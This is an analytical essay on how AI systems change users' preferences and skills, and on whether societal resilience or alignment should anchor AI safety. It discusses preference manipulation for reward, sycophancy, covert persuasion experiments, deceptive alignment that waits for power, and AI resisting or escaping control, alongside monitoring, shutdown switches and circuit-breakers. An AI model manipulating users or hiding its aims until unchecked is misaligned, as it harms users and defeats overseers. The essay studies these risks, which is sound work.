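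### Two evenings with a video app

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards from each step, using one fixed standard throughout. Carroll and colleagues let the standard vary with the user's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Leaving out the rest of the world, the total becomes

score = R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θₙ, aₙ)

where each *a* is something the system does and each θ is the state of mind used to judge it. The system's actions can change the user's state of mind, and the formula does not say which θ to use.

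Suppose a video app shows a man either a film or a stream of short clips on each of two evenings. At first he would rate a film 6 and clips 3. But one evening of clips permanently changes his taste, so that he would then rate a film 2 and clips 10. If the app's developers judge each evening by his taste at the time, two films score 6 + 6 = 12 and two evenings of clips score 3 + 10 = 13. One evening of each scores 9 at most. The app therefore scores highest by showing him clips on both evenings, which makes his first evening worse but changes his taste so that he rates the second more highly.

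Whether this is good for him depends on which taste counts.

| Taste that counts | Two films | Two evenings of clips |
|---|---|---|
| His taste at the time | 12 | 13 |
| The taste he started with | 12 | 6 |
| The taste he ends up with | 12 | 20 |

We might instead ask which he would prefer if he could calmly compare both tastes. Perhaps he would give films 7 and clips 4, so that films score higher overall, by 14 to 8. But he might decide that he had only ever watched films to impress his friends, and give films 4 and clips 6. Clips would then score higher, by 12 to 8. The app's data would be the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If the same numbers are given a different story, the system's influence can seem to benefit him.

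Each standard also has its own problems. If taste at the time counts, the incentive to change him grows with every evening, since clips now score 10 where films would have scored 6. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple case with one irreversible change of taste, that a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change a person if the changed person yields a higher average score in the long run. Planning less far ahead does not reliably prevent this kind of problem. An app that planned only one evening ahead would show the film, but it might also show clickbait, which raises a user's score now and reduces his trust later.

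Judging by the taste he started with protects the film-lover, but it can also trap people in their original preferences. A therapy chatbot that follows a man's original outlook might keep encouraging his unhealthy habits of thought after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Acting on people's original preferences can even turn them against those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system acting on his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

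Judging by the taste he ends up with is the most permissive standard, because one evening of clips is enough to meet it. Afterwards, he would rate that evening 10 and a film 6. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF resembles this standard, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The resemblance is loose, because the raters are often not the users and may see only one answer, but it helps explain why models trained this way tend towards sycophancy.

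Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, under which a system must be at least as good as no system by the standards of every state of mind the user could reach. Suppose the man would otherwise read, which scores 5 an evening under either taste, or 10 in total. Two films score only 4 under the altered taste. Under the original taste, two evenings of clips score 6, and one evening of each scores 9. Every option scores below 10 under one of the tastes, so the app must stay off. This seems too strict, since the films are ruled out by a taste he will never have unless the app gives it to him.

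### When the target moves

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that change what they predict. An example is a policing program that sends patrols wherever the police have recorded the most crime. Großmann applies the idea to alignment and uses "performative target shift" to describe how an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values people later use to judge it.

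The video app shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose its developers retrain it every night on the man's latest taste, and it plans only one evening ahead. While he prefers films, it shows him films and his taste doesn't change. If he once sees an evening of clips, perhaps because the developers are running a test, he comes to prefer clips and the retrained app shows him nothing else. Either way, developers who check whether the app suits him will find that it does.

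Großmann thinks the same could happen to a whole society. If years of contact with AI make people more willing to let it act independently, they will judge the next systems by more lenient standards. This is a good reason not to treat agreement with people's current preferences as proof of alignment. But it does not show that the change is bad, because teachers, novels and friends also change the standards by which we later judge them.

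### Fitting people to AI

If people and AI influence each other, perhaps alignment should address both directions. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed 411 papers from 2019 to early 2024 and concluded that most alignment research covers only one. Their "bidirectional" alignment combines fitting AI to people, through training, customisation and evaluation, with what they call aligning humans to AI, which means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adjust to AI systems.

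The second half includes teaching people how AI works, adjusting their trust to a system's record, auditing deployed systems and training supervisors to spot and stop risky behaviour. Shen and colleagues found a lot of research on explaining a model's decisions but much less on teaching people the general skills to use and question AI. Most of the studies of collaboration also assumed that the AI was an assistant less capable than its user, so they reveal little about how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor.

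In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, the historian Dagomar Degroot (2026) makes the stronger claim that humanity should also align itself with AI's needs. He asks what we owe to our "potential synthetic descendants" and sees disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the exploitation of increasingly capable machines. He thinks these echoes should change our approach even if machines never truly think like people. Alignment, he argues, should help machines understand what they are instead of enslaving them.

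One weakness of the analogy is that colonised peoples had interests before anyone colonised them, whereas a developer's training largely determines what an AI system appears to want. If a company trained its model to ask for more computing power and fewer restrictions, people who deferred to those requests would be deferring to the company. A system that could suffer would have a claim on us wherever its wants came from, but the claim would rest on its ability to suffer, not on its other abilities.

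A more common worry is that people are already adapting too readily. In *The Real Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Martin Lenz (2026) argues that the real problem is people's tendency to align with AI, and points out that writing is becoming more alike in tone and argument. He observes that people have always conformed to what they think others expect, for example by hiding their accents or changing how they gave talks once PowerPoint arrived. This history makes the tendency plausible, but also suggests that AI is not a special case.

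People may also adjust to AI by giving up on what they wanted. Someone who can no longer reach a human doctor, for example, may come to say that she prefers the chatbot. In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) offer a better standard for adaptation, which is whether people can still act effectively for their own purposes. They suggest giving less experienced workers occasional tasks without AI, to see whether AI is speeding up their learning or hiding a loss of skill.

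### Opinions, values and tastes

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI changes people. In the largest test of covert influence, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

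| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from no effect, though an effect is just detectable on the finer measure. One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. But the lack of opportunities doesn't fully explain the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did see the arguments moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose earlier chats offered more openings were no more persuaded. The weekly surveys showed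 no sign of an effect building up over time.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could covertly sway millions of voters by changing a chatbot's instructions. It is much weaker evidence against slow changes in values. The experiment lasted only eight weeks and concerned an opinion about one policy rather than a value. A chatbot can bring up basic income only when the conversation allows it, but it can be flattering, patient or quick to supply an answer in every conversation. The experiment also used a fixed instruction, whereas the system that Carroll and colleagues worry about learns from its rewards which kinds of influence work. The covertly persuaded users found the chatbot more biased and were less keen to go on using it, which would give a company some reason to stop. That reason is missing in the video app example, where the man likes the app more after it has changed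 him.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values by asking 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to fill in a standard questionnaire about their own values. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The rest read a fixed list of AI-generated considerations. Those who had the conversation then gave more weight to personal concerns, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, and it had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI.

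A shift that lasts less than an hour hardly amounts to new values, but it may influence a decision that lasts for years. People often consult a chatbot when they are deciding something, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where their partner does not want to live.

The closest real case to the video app comes from research on emotional support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People who talked to the AI, including those who had wanted a human, became more willing to choose an AI afterwards. In a separate study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI for 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when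 the conversations had turned personal.

These results could mean that participants found the AI kinder than they had expected, in which case their preferences simply became better informed. They could also mean that participants grew used to a listener who never interrupts or needs anything in return, and came to see other people as hard work. We cannot tell which happened from a survey of what they prefer afterwards, though we would probably welcome the first change and regret the second.

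### Dependence and skill

People can also lose abilities without changing their values. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants worked through fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had been given the assistant solved 71 per cent of these, while those who had worked alone solved 77 per cent.

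Most of the loss was among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. The two groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but they chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so some other difference between them may explain the gap. The session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget fractions. The participants had more likely missed some practice and lost some patience. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

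Evidence of experts losing established skills is weaker. In a 2025 study of colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unassisted procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that deskilling and addiction are overlooked AI risks, treats the drop as real damage to the doctors' ability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published objections that the study covered only nineteen doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

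AI can also help people learn. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi cite a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which those with an AI assistant performed about as well after two months as those without one did after more than six. But that comparison measures their performance while using the assistant, and the worry is about what they could do without it.

Whether a lost skill matters depends on whether anyone will need it again. Few people miss doing long division by hand. For alignment, the most important skills are the ones people use to check AI systems. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people less likely to believe false stories but worse at spotting fakes on their own. If the same happens to the people who rate a model's answers, its developers will train it on worse judgements and won't be able to see the decline from the ratings.

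### Manipulation as an alignment problem

Defenders of alignment research can reply that they already know about these problems. Russell, who warned that machines may mould people's preferences, is one of Carroll's co-authors, and Carlsmith thinks developers must deal with manipulation before they rely on advanced systems for help. Researchers are also studying the ordinary influence of assistants. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days, and personalising the model changed how they sought advice and shared information. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion must appear in a chatbot's responses, so outside auditors could look for it.

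This is a fair answer to the charge that the field has ignored influence, and it shows that a system that changes people against their wishes is misaligned in the ordinary sense. But it does not establish which changes are against their wishes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either permits influence people would not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. They remain cautiously hopeful because people can help friends who change without a theory of how to do it. They also admit that companies often have commercial reasons to influence users against the users' own interests, while friends usually do not.

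The proposed remedies can also work against each other. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models assistants that hold people to their past preferences and finds that people become worse off the more strongly the assistants do this. It suggests that assistants could offset part of the harm by updating their estimates of each user's preferences more quickly. That would help someone who had outgrown her old tastes, but it would also mean that the video app registered its user's new preference for clips after a single evening.

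## The case for building safety on society's capacity to adapt

Most of the changes described so far are unplanned, but people can also adapt on purpose. When cars made roads dangerous, Britain brought in speed limits and ran safety campaigns, which helped to reduce pedestrian deaths. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) want societies to prepare for AI in the same deliberate way. Other critics go further and think a society's capacity to adapt should be its main protection. Their case depends on having enough time between a new capability and serious harm, and on having good places to intervene outside the model. It does not depend on alignment research failing.

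### Forty years of dynamos

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as the large language model. *Application* turns a method into a product. *Adoption* happens when a person or firm decides to use the product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to the structure of firms, social norms and the law. The later stages depend on how fast people and organisations can change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

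The main example in the argument for adaptation is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, dynamos made little visible difference to productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant giving workers more freedom and changing how they hired and trained them. Industries had to learn this by experiment.

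AI faces similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so some of the cases it flagged in testing were ones a doctor had already spotted. The program AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could expand testing on real roads only as fast as safety allowed.

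The comparison with electricity is better evidence about AI's benefits than about its dangers, because a factory has to reorganise before it gains much from a new technology, while a fraudster can use it right away. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, and instead base their argument about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. AI also differs from electricity in that it might be able to advise people on how to rebuild a factory.

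### Keeping power from capable systems

Alignment tries to prevent powerful AI systems from causing harm by making them benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on keeping capable systems from becoming powerful, because organisations can decide how much power to give them.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent may be able to write software or talk its way past a receptionist, but its power over the company's money depends on what the bank lets it do. If the bank accepts at most 20 payments a day from the agent, each of up to £5,000, the company can lose no more than £100,000 a day, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. If every payment is also held overnight and a manager can cancel it, the company may lose nothing. These limits work as long as the agent can't use its other abilities to get round them, for example by persuading a clerk to raise them.

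Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that fall between having a person approve every payment and trusting the model, such as audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks unusual, and simpler, more reliable programs that check more capable ones. They think requiring approval for every payment would either lead the person to approve payments without checking them or leave the company behind less careful competitors. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as many factory workers now supervise machines.

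Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do most of this for their own benefit, with some pressure from regulators, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These examples are encouraging, but they are few and come from an industry where crashes are easy to trace to a particular car. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media companies have faced much weaker pressure, because social harms are hard to trace to a particular algorithm.

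Competition can also push firms to loosen control, since every limit on the payment agent slows it down. Kulveit and colleagues feared that firms that insist on human oversight would lose business to firms that do not. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces may have the strongest reasons to hand power to their systems.

### What a model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse dangerous requests can never be the main defence against misuse, although many people regard it that way. They argue that whether a request is dangerous often depends on facts the model does not have. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into giving away passwords. The criminal might use AI to search social media for a company's employees, pick out the ones who have posted personal details, and write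 each of them a friendly email. Each of these tasks also has innocent uses. Only the criminal's software connects them, so a model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for fraud or marketing.

A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest businesses. A developer could instead give it more context, such as the user's search history, but anyone who broke into the system could then steal that information. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences must lie downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers that warn of fake websites, secure operating systems and staff training. They still credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs and deterring casual wrongdoers.

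This argument is strong for models but weaker for the companies that run them, because a provider can look for suspicious patterns across all the requests from one account, unless the criminal spreads them over several accounts or uses a downloaded model.

The argument also applies much better to misuse than to misalignment. A model that helps a fraudster lacks some context, but a lack of context doesn't explain why a model would deceive its own operators. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the same downstream defences will help in both cases, since a power station secured against criminals is also harder for a rogue AI system to attack. That is true, but how much these defences help against a rogue AI system depends on how far its abilities exceed the criminals'.

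### Failing while the stakes are low

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor think a dangerously misaligned system would not get far is that organisations normally give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system that took its instructions too literally would therefore fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

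Giving a system minor tasks first protects very well against ordinary faults. Suppose a system has a fault that shows up at random in one task in a thousand. If a company gives it 10,000 minor tasks first, the chance that the fault never appears is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But a system that misbehaves only when it has enough power to get away with it will complete all 10,000 tasks perfectly, and the company will then give it that power because of its good record.

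Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this possibility, which researchers call deceptive alignment, but regard it as an important engineering problem rather than an impending catastrophe. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals, that AI can help to detect deception, and that a system that passed every test would still face the downstream defences. This reasonably answers the claim that deception must succeed, but it makes the argument from early failure depend on interpretability and tests for deception, and alignment researchers do much of the work on both.

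Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected the limits of their measurements, and further observations settled the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation now would tell us whether it will happen. However, a risk can be speculative in this sense and still be large. Nobody would have ignored a 2 per cent chance of impact while waiting for better measurements, so the comparison supports doing the research on misalignment quickly.

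### When only a few hold the technology

People who fear misuse or takeover often propose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. Governments could restrict exports of advanced chips, require licences for building powerful models, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such limits are hard to enforce, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think the limits would create new dangers even if they worked. If a thousand hospitals, banks and town councils relied on the same model, anyone who found a flaw in it could attack all of them. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. The limits would also concentrate power in the companies and governments that kept access,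 and only those companies' researchers could study the best models closely enough to make them safer.

In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that the controls would have to keep tightening. Restricting open-weight models might lead to controls on access to other companies' models, and then on what researchers may publish. They note that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government eventually gave up most of these controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They also warn that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the policy, and that the damage would be greater if governments had relied on the policy and prepared nothing else.

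Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their account of AI's economic effects. But he thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because new abilities can surprise even the developers, so governments may have to stop companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out every restriction. They call chip export controls a modest measure and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they want a stronger justification for rules that restrict companies instead of wrongdoers, act on harms that have not yet happened, or bypass the normal lawmaking process.

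Their objection is weakest if they are wrong about superintelligence. In the 2025 essay, they sort policies that promote resilience into four groups. They think three of these groups, which include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. The fourth includes encouraging competition and open model releases, which they admit might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas a government can reverse its competition policy.

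### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish adaptation from measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them. Adaptation takes the available capabilities as given and changes the rest of society. They compare this to climate policy, in which governments can cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They want both kinds of measure for AI, but expect capabilities to become harder to control as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

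In their model, someone develops a capability and it becomes available. Someone then uses it dangerously, causing an initial harm that leads to wider damage. Adaptation can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the wider damage.

Bernardi and colleagues apply this to a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails to a weapons company's staff. The company can help avoid the attack by making its employees' names and addresses harder to find, and governments can help by making punishment more likely. If the emails arrive anyway, the company can defend itself by training staff to recognise them, flagging suspicious messages, and letting only a few people open sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets the files and sells them to a foreign state, false documents planted earlier among the real ones can limit the damage. The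 government can also discourage employees from going to work for the buyer, who may need know-how that nobody has written down.

Small improvements at each stage combine into a large one. Suppose that criminals attack 100 companies a year, that one attack in ten succeeds, and that each success costs $1 million, for a total of $10 million. AI then makes attacks so cheap that there are 800 a year, and the total rises to $80 million. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defence halves their success rate and remedies halve the cost of each success, the total falls back to $10 million (400 × 0.05 × $0.5 million) without any change to the AI.

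This calculation suits harms that are frequent and survivable. Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions leave more and more important decisions to AI. Regulators could keep AI out of some decisions until it had proved trustworthy, much as they keep new medicines off the market until they have been tested. Governments could require a human decision before any nuclear launch and protect whistleblowers. If an AI system in charge of a company made harmful decisions, an agency could remove it. But the suggested defences also include investing heavily in making AI systems act as we wish even when people cannot supervise them, which is alignment research. Adaptation therefore partly depends on alignment when it comes to the danger that alignment researchers worry about most.

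Bernardi and colleagues define a resilient society as one that can keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. Societies have often been slow at this. They took decades to act against smoking after its dangers became widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues admit that such delays would be especially serious if some of the damage from AI became permanent before the cycle was complete.

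### How long society stays exposed

The policy researcher Helen Toner offers a way to think about these delays in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI may soon help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, and that society is not ready. She distinguishes between restricting the most advanced systems at any given time and restricting a fixed level of capability. The most advanced systems need huge numbers of chips, which governments can track. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a virus, soon becomes cheap however much it cost at first. Toner imagines a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch only enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large garden, because soil contains traces of uranium.

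So she thinks society should use the time before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer, to build defences. Suppose a leading laboratory's new model can find serious weaknesses in the software that controls power grids. If models with the same ability become widely available 8 months later, and grid operators need 24 months to fix their systems, the grids will be exposed for 16 months.

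Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of dangerous capabilities, and researchers can forecast them so that work on defences starts sooner. Governments can also try to speed up that work. The table adds these measures one at a time to the power grid example.

| Measure added | Months to prepare | Months the work takes | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
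| None | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Wide release comes 4 months later | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Forecasters give 6 months' warning | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Operators finish 6 months faster | 18 | 18 | 0 |

In practice, some defences start working before the last day, so operators who protect the most important stations first would be less exposed than these figures suggest. But the buffer may also be shorter than it looks, because a criminal could steal an advanced model and use it before its wide release.

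The figures also apply only if society faces one danger at a time. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every 6 months, and each gives 8 months to prepare but needs 24 months of work. Governments and companies would have four large defence projects under way at once, and at any time two or three dangers would have arrived before their defences were finished. Faster AI progress would increase both numbers even if each buffer stayed the same length. Toner says she doesn't much like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

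This approach is compatible with some of what advocates of nonproliferation want. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, and that this makes resilience more urgent. Toner agrees about the urgency but thinks a few months' delay is valuable. She also says that her argument does not cover takeover by AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

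### Measuring resilience

A government that wants to rely on resilience needs to know how much it has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms, and describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure a country's readiness before a shock arrives.

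Their framework has three parts. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that expose a country to harm, coping capacity covers what it can do immediately after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers its longer-term preparations. An assessor chooses proxies for each part and looks for data on them.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services | Population health and density |
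| Coping capacity | Incident response, speed of installing security fixes | Emergency services, medical stockpiles |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks |

Gandhi and colleagues tried this out on Australia, using public data. They found some things to improve, such as medical stockpiles and the government's cybersecurity. But they struggled to judge whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no defined ideal and no comparable scores for other countries. Many of their sources ranked countries, and a country could come tenth in the world without being prepared well enough.

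Some of the indicators are also only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals from its number of users on GitHub, where programmers share code. Two countries could have the same number of users even if most worked on games in one and hospital security in the other. Nobody knows how much weight to give each indicator, because there have been few AI-related shocks to test them against. Gandhi and colleagues recognise these limits and call their framework a preliminary input to risk assessment.

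They hope AI developers will use the framework too, perhaps by making models refuse more requests where a country's defences are weak. Varying refusals by country would be difficult for cyberattacks, since a criminal in a well-defended country can attack a hospital in a badly defended one. A better use might be to show governments where to spend money. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to assess how much each company contributes to society's resilience against the risks of AI agents, which at least makes it easier to see who should act on the result.

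### Preparing to lose control

Gandhi and colleagues left out loss of control because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to measure a country's readiness for it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) tries to work out what readiness would mean, starting from the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Resilience aims to keep recovery possible if alignment fails to prevent such a loss.

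One way to adapt is to keep some controls that software cannot override. Power stations could have physical shutdown switches, and robot hardware could be designed to stop working without regular authorisation from equipment that people control. Gruetzemacher argues that people do not have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can design safeguards that rest on physical and mathematical limits.

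People must also be able to survive the use of these controls. Shutting down data centres, networks or a power grid could interrupt supplies of food and medicine, and a government that expected mass hunger might hesitate until it was too late. Emergency stocks and backup power would therefore make governments more likely to order a shutdown when it was needed. Gruetzemacher thinks the harm from an emergency measure should be roughly proportional to the harm from the incident, so governments need several levels of response.

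Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, such as trading agents that start reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow. Stock exchanges use similar circuit-breakers to halt trading when prices fall too fast. A halt stops the agents from reacting to one another, and operators can usually restart the market soon afterwards. A system that deliberately resists control is much harder to deal with, because it can adapt to each measure and may wait for people to relax.

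Gruetzemacher also expects good preparation to deter such a system from trying. This fits the earlier calculation in which a system with a one-in-ten chance of success resisted its operators at most one time in ten. But that calculation assumed the system would lose something it valued if it failed, and a system might also misjudge its chances.

These measures are easier to agree on than alignment or a pause in development, and Gruetzemacher thinks work on some of them could start immediately. Many would also be useful in a flood or a war. But Gruetzemacher's framework sets aside the problem of detecting a loss of control, and a physical switch doesn't help if nobody realises they should use it. The framework also assumes that systems that are secure today would remain secure against a superintelligence. This kind of resilience is therefore most useful against AI systems that fail visibly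 or try to take control too early, and offers much less protection against one that people trust until they depend on it.

### One defence among several

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the case for adaptation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, as they launched the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology but expect its effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by its capabilities. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment is one part and resilience, which they call "the most neglected component today", becomes central.

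Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. The first, in which they include both the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Those critics therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. The second group treats existing institutions as fixed and wants AI to fit them. For example, if someone predicts that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, a sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials cause delay, but think the next question should be how to make them faster without making them less safe.

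Others also think resilience gets too little attention. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* contrasts the detailed plans for building and aligning AI with the thin discussion of how to prepare society for it. But even the industry does not neglect resilience entirely. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out plans to fund biosecurity and to help secure organisations that cannot afford strong cyber defences.

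The founders of STABL have changed their position on alignment less than the new wording might suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor already accepted in 2025 that alignment had a limited role. They have moved further on the speed of AI progress. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) argued that people need not worry so much about how fast capabilities develop, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself. Two months later, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the AI 2027 team published in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor still expected gradual economic growth of the kind that earlier technologies had brought.

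Kapoor and colleagues now say they take recursive self-improvement seriously, and they plan to measure progress towards it to give society early warning. They remain sceptical that it has arrived. In their first tests, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They also concede that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", though they object to people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. They say today's institutions provide stability but need serious reform, which makes adaptation a larger task than adding safeguards to those institutions.

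Their interest in self-improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that the speed of progress matters little. If AI learns to do AI research, the companies that built it will use it first, without having to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise. New capabilities could then appear faster than defenders can deal with them, even if the rest of the economy changes slowly. Slowing development as a whole would give people more time to prepare for all dangerous capabilities, not just for one whose release is delayed.

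## The case for keeping alignment central

Societies mostly learn to live with a technology through its failures. Engineers study what went wrong, regulators change the rules, and the next accident becomes a little less likely. Those who want to keep alignment central to AI safety accept that this often works, but argue that it would fail against a misaligned system far more capable than people. They also argue that even where it works, it will increasingly depend on AI that people can trust.

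### When the first serious mistake is the last

Commercial flying became very safe as people learned from accidents, but the process was slow. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) reports that only about one flight in 16 million now ends in a fatal accident. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall to about a hundredth of their earlier level, although everyone involved wanted planes to be safe. Barak doubts that institutions will have 50 years to adapt to AI. Air safety also has a simple measure, whether the plane landed safely, while a general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

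The irreversibility argument, which rests on premise 5, is that some accidents leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a serious accident, and people will fix it only after they have seen one. On average they will wait ten years. They can fix the fault after a plane crash, but not after a permanent loss of control. Their chance of avoiding such a loss for 50 years is 0.9^50, or about half of 1 per cent.

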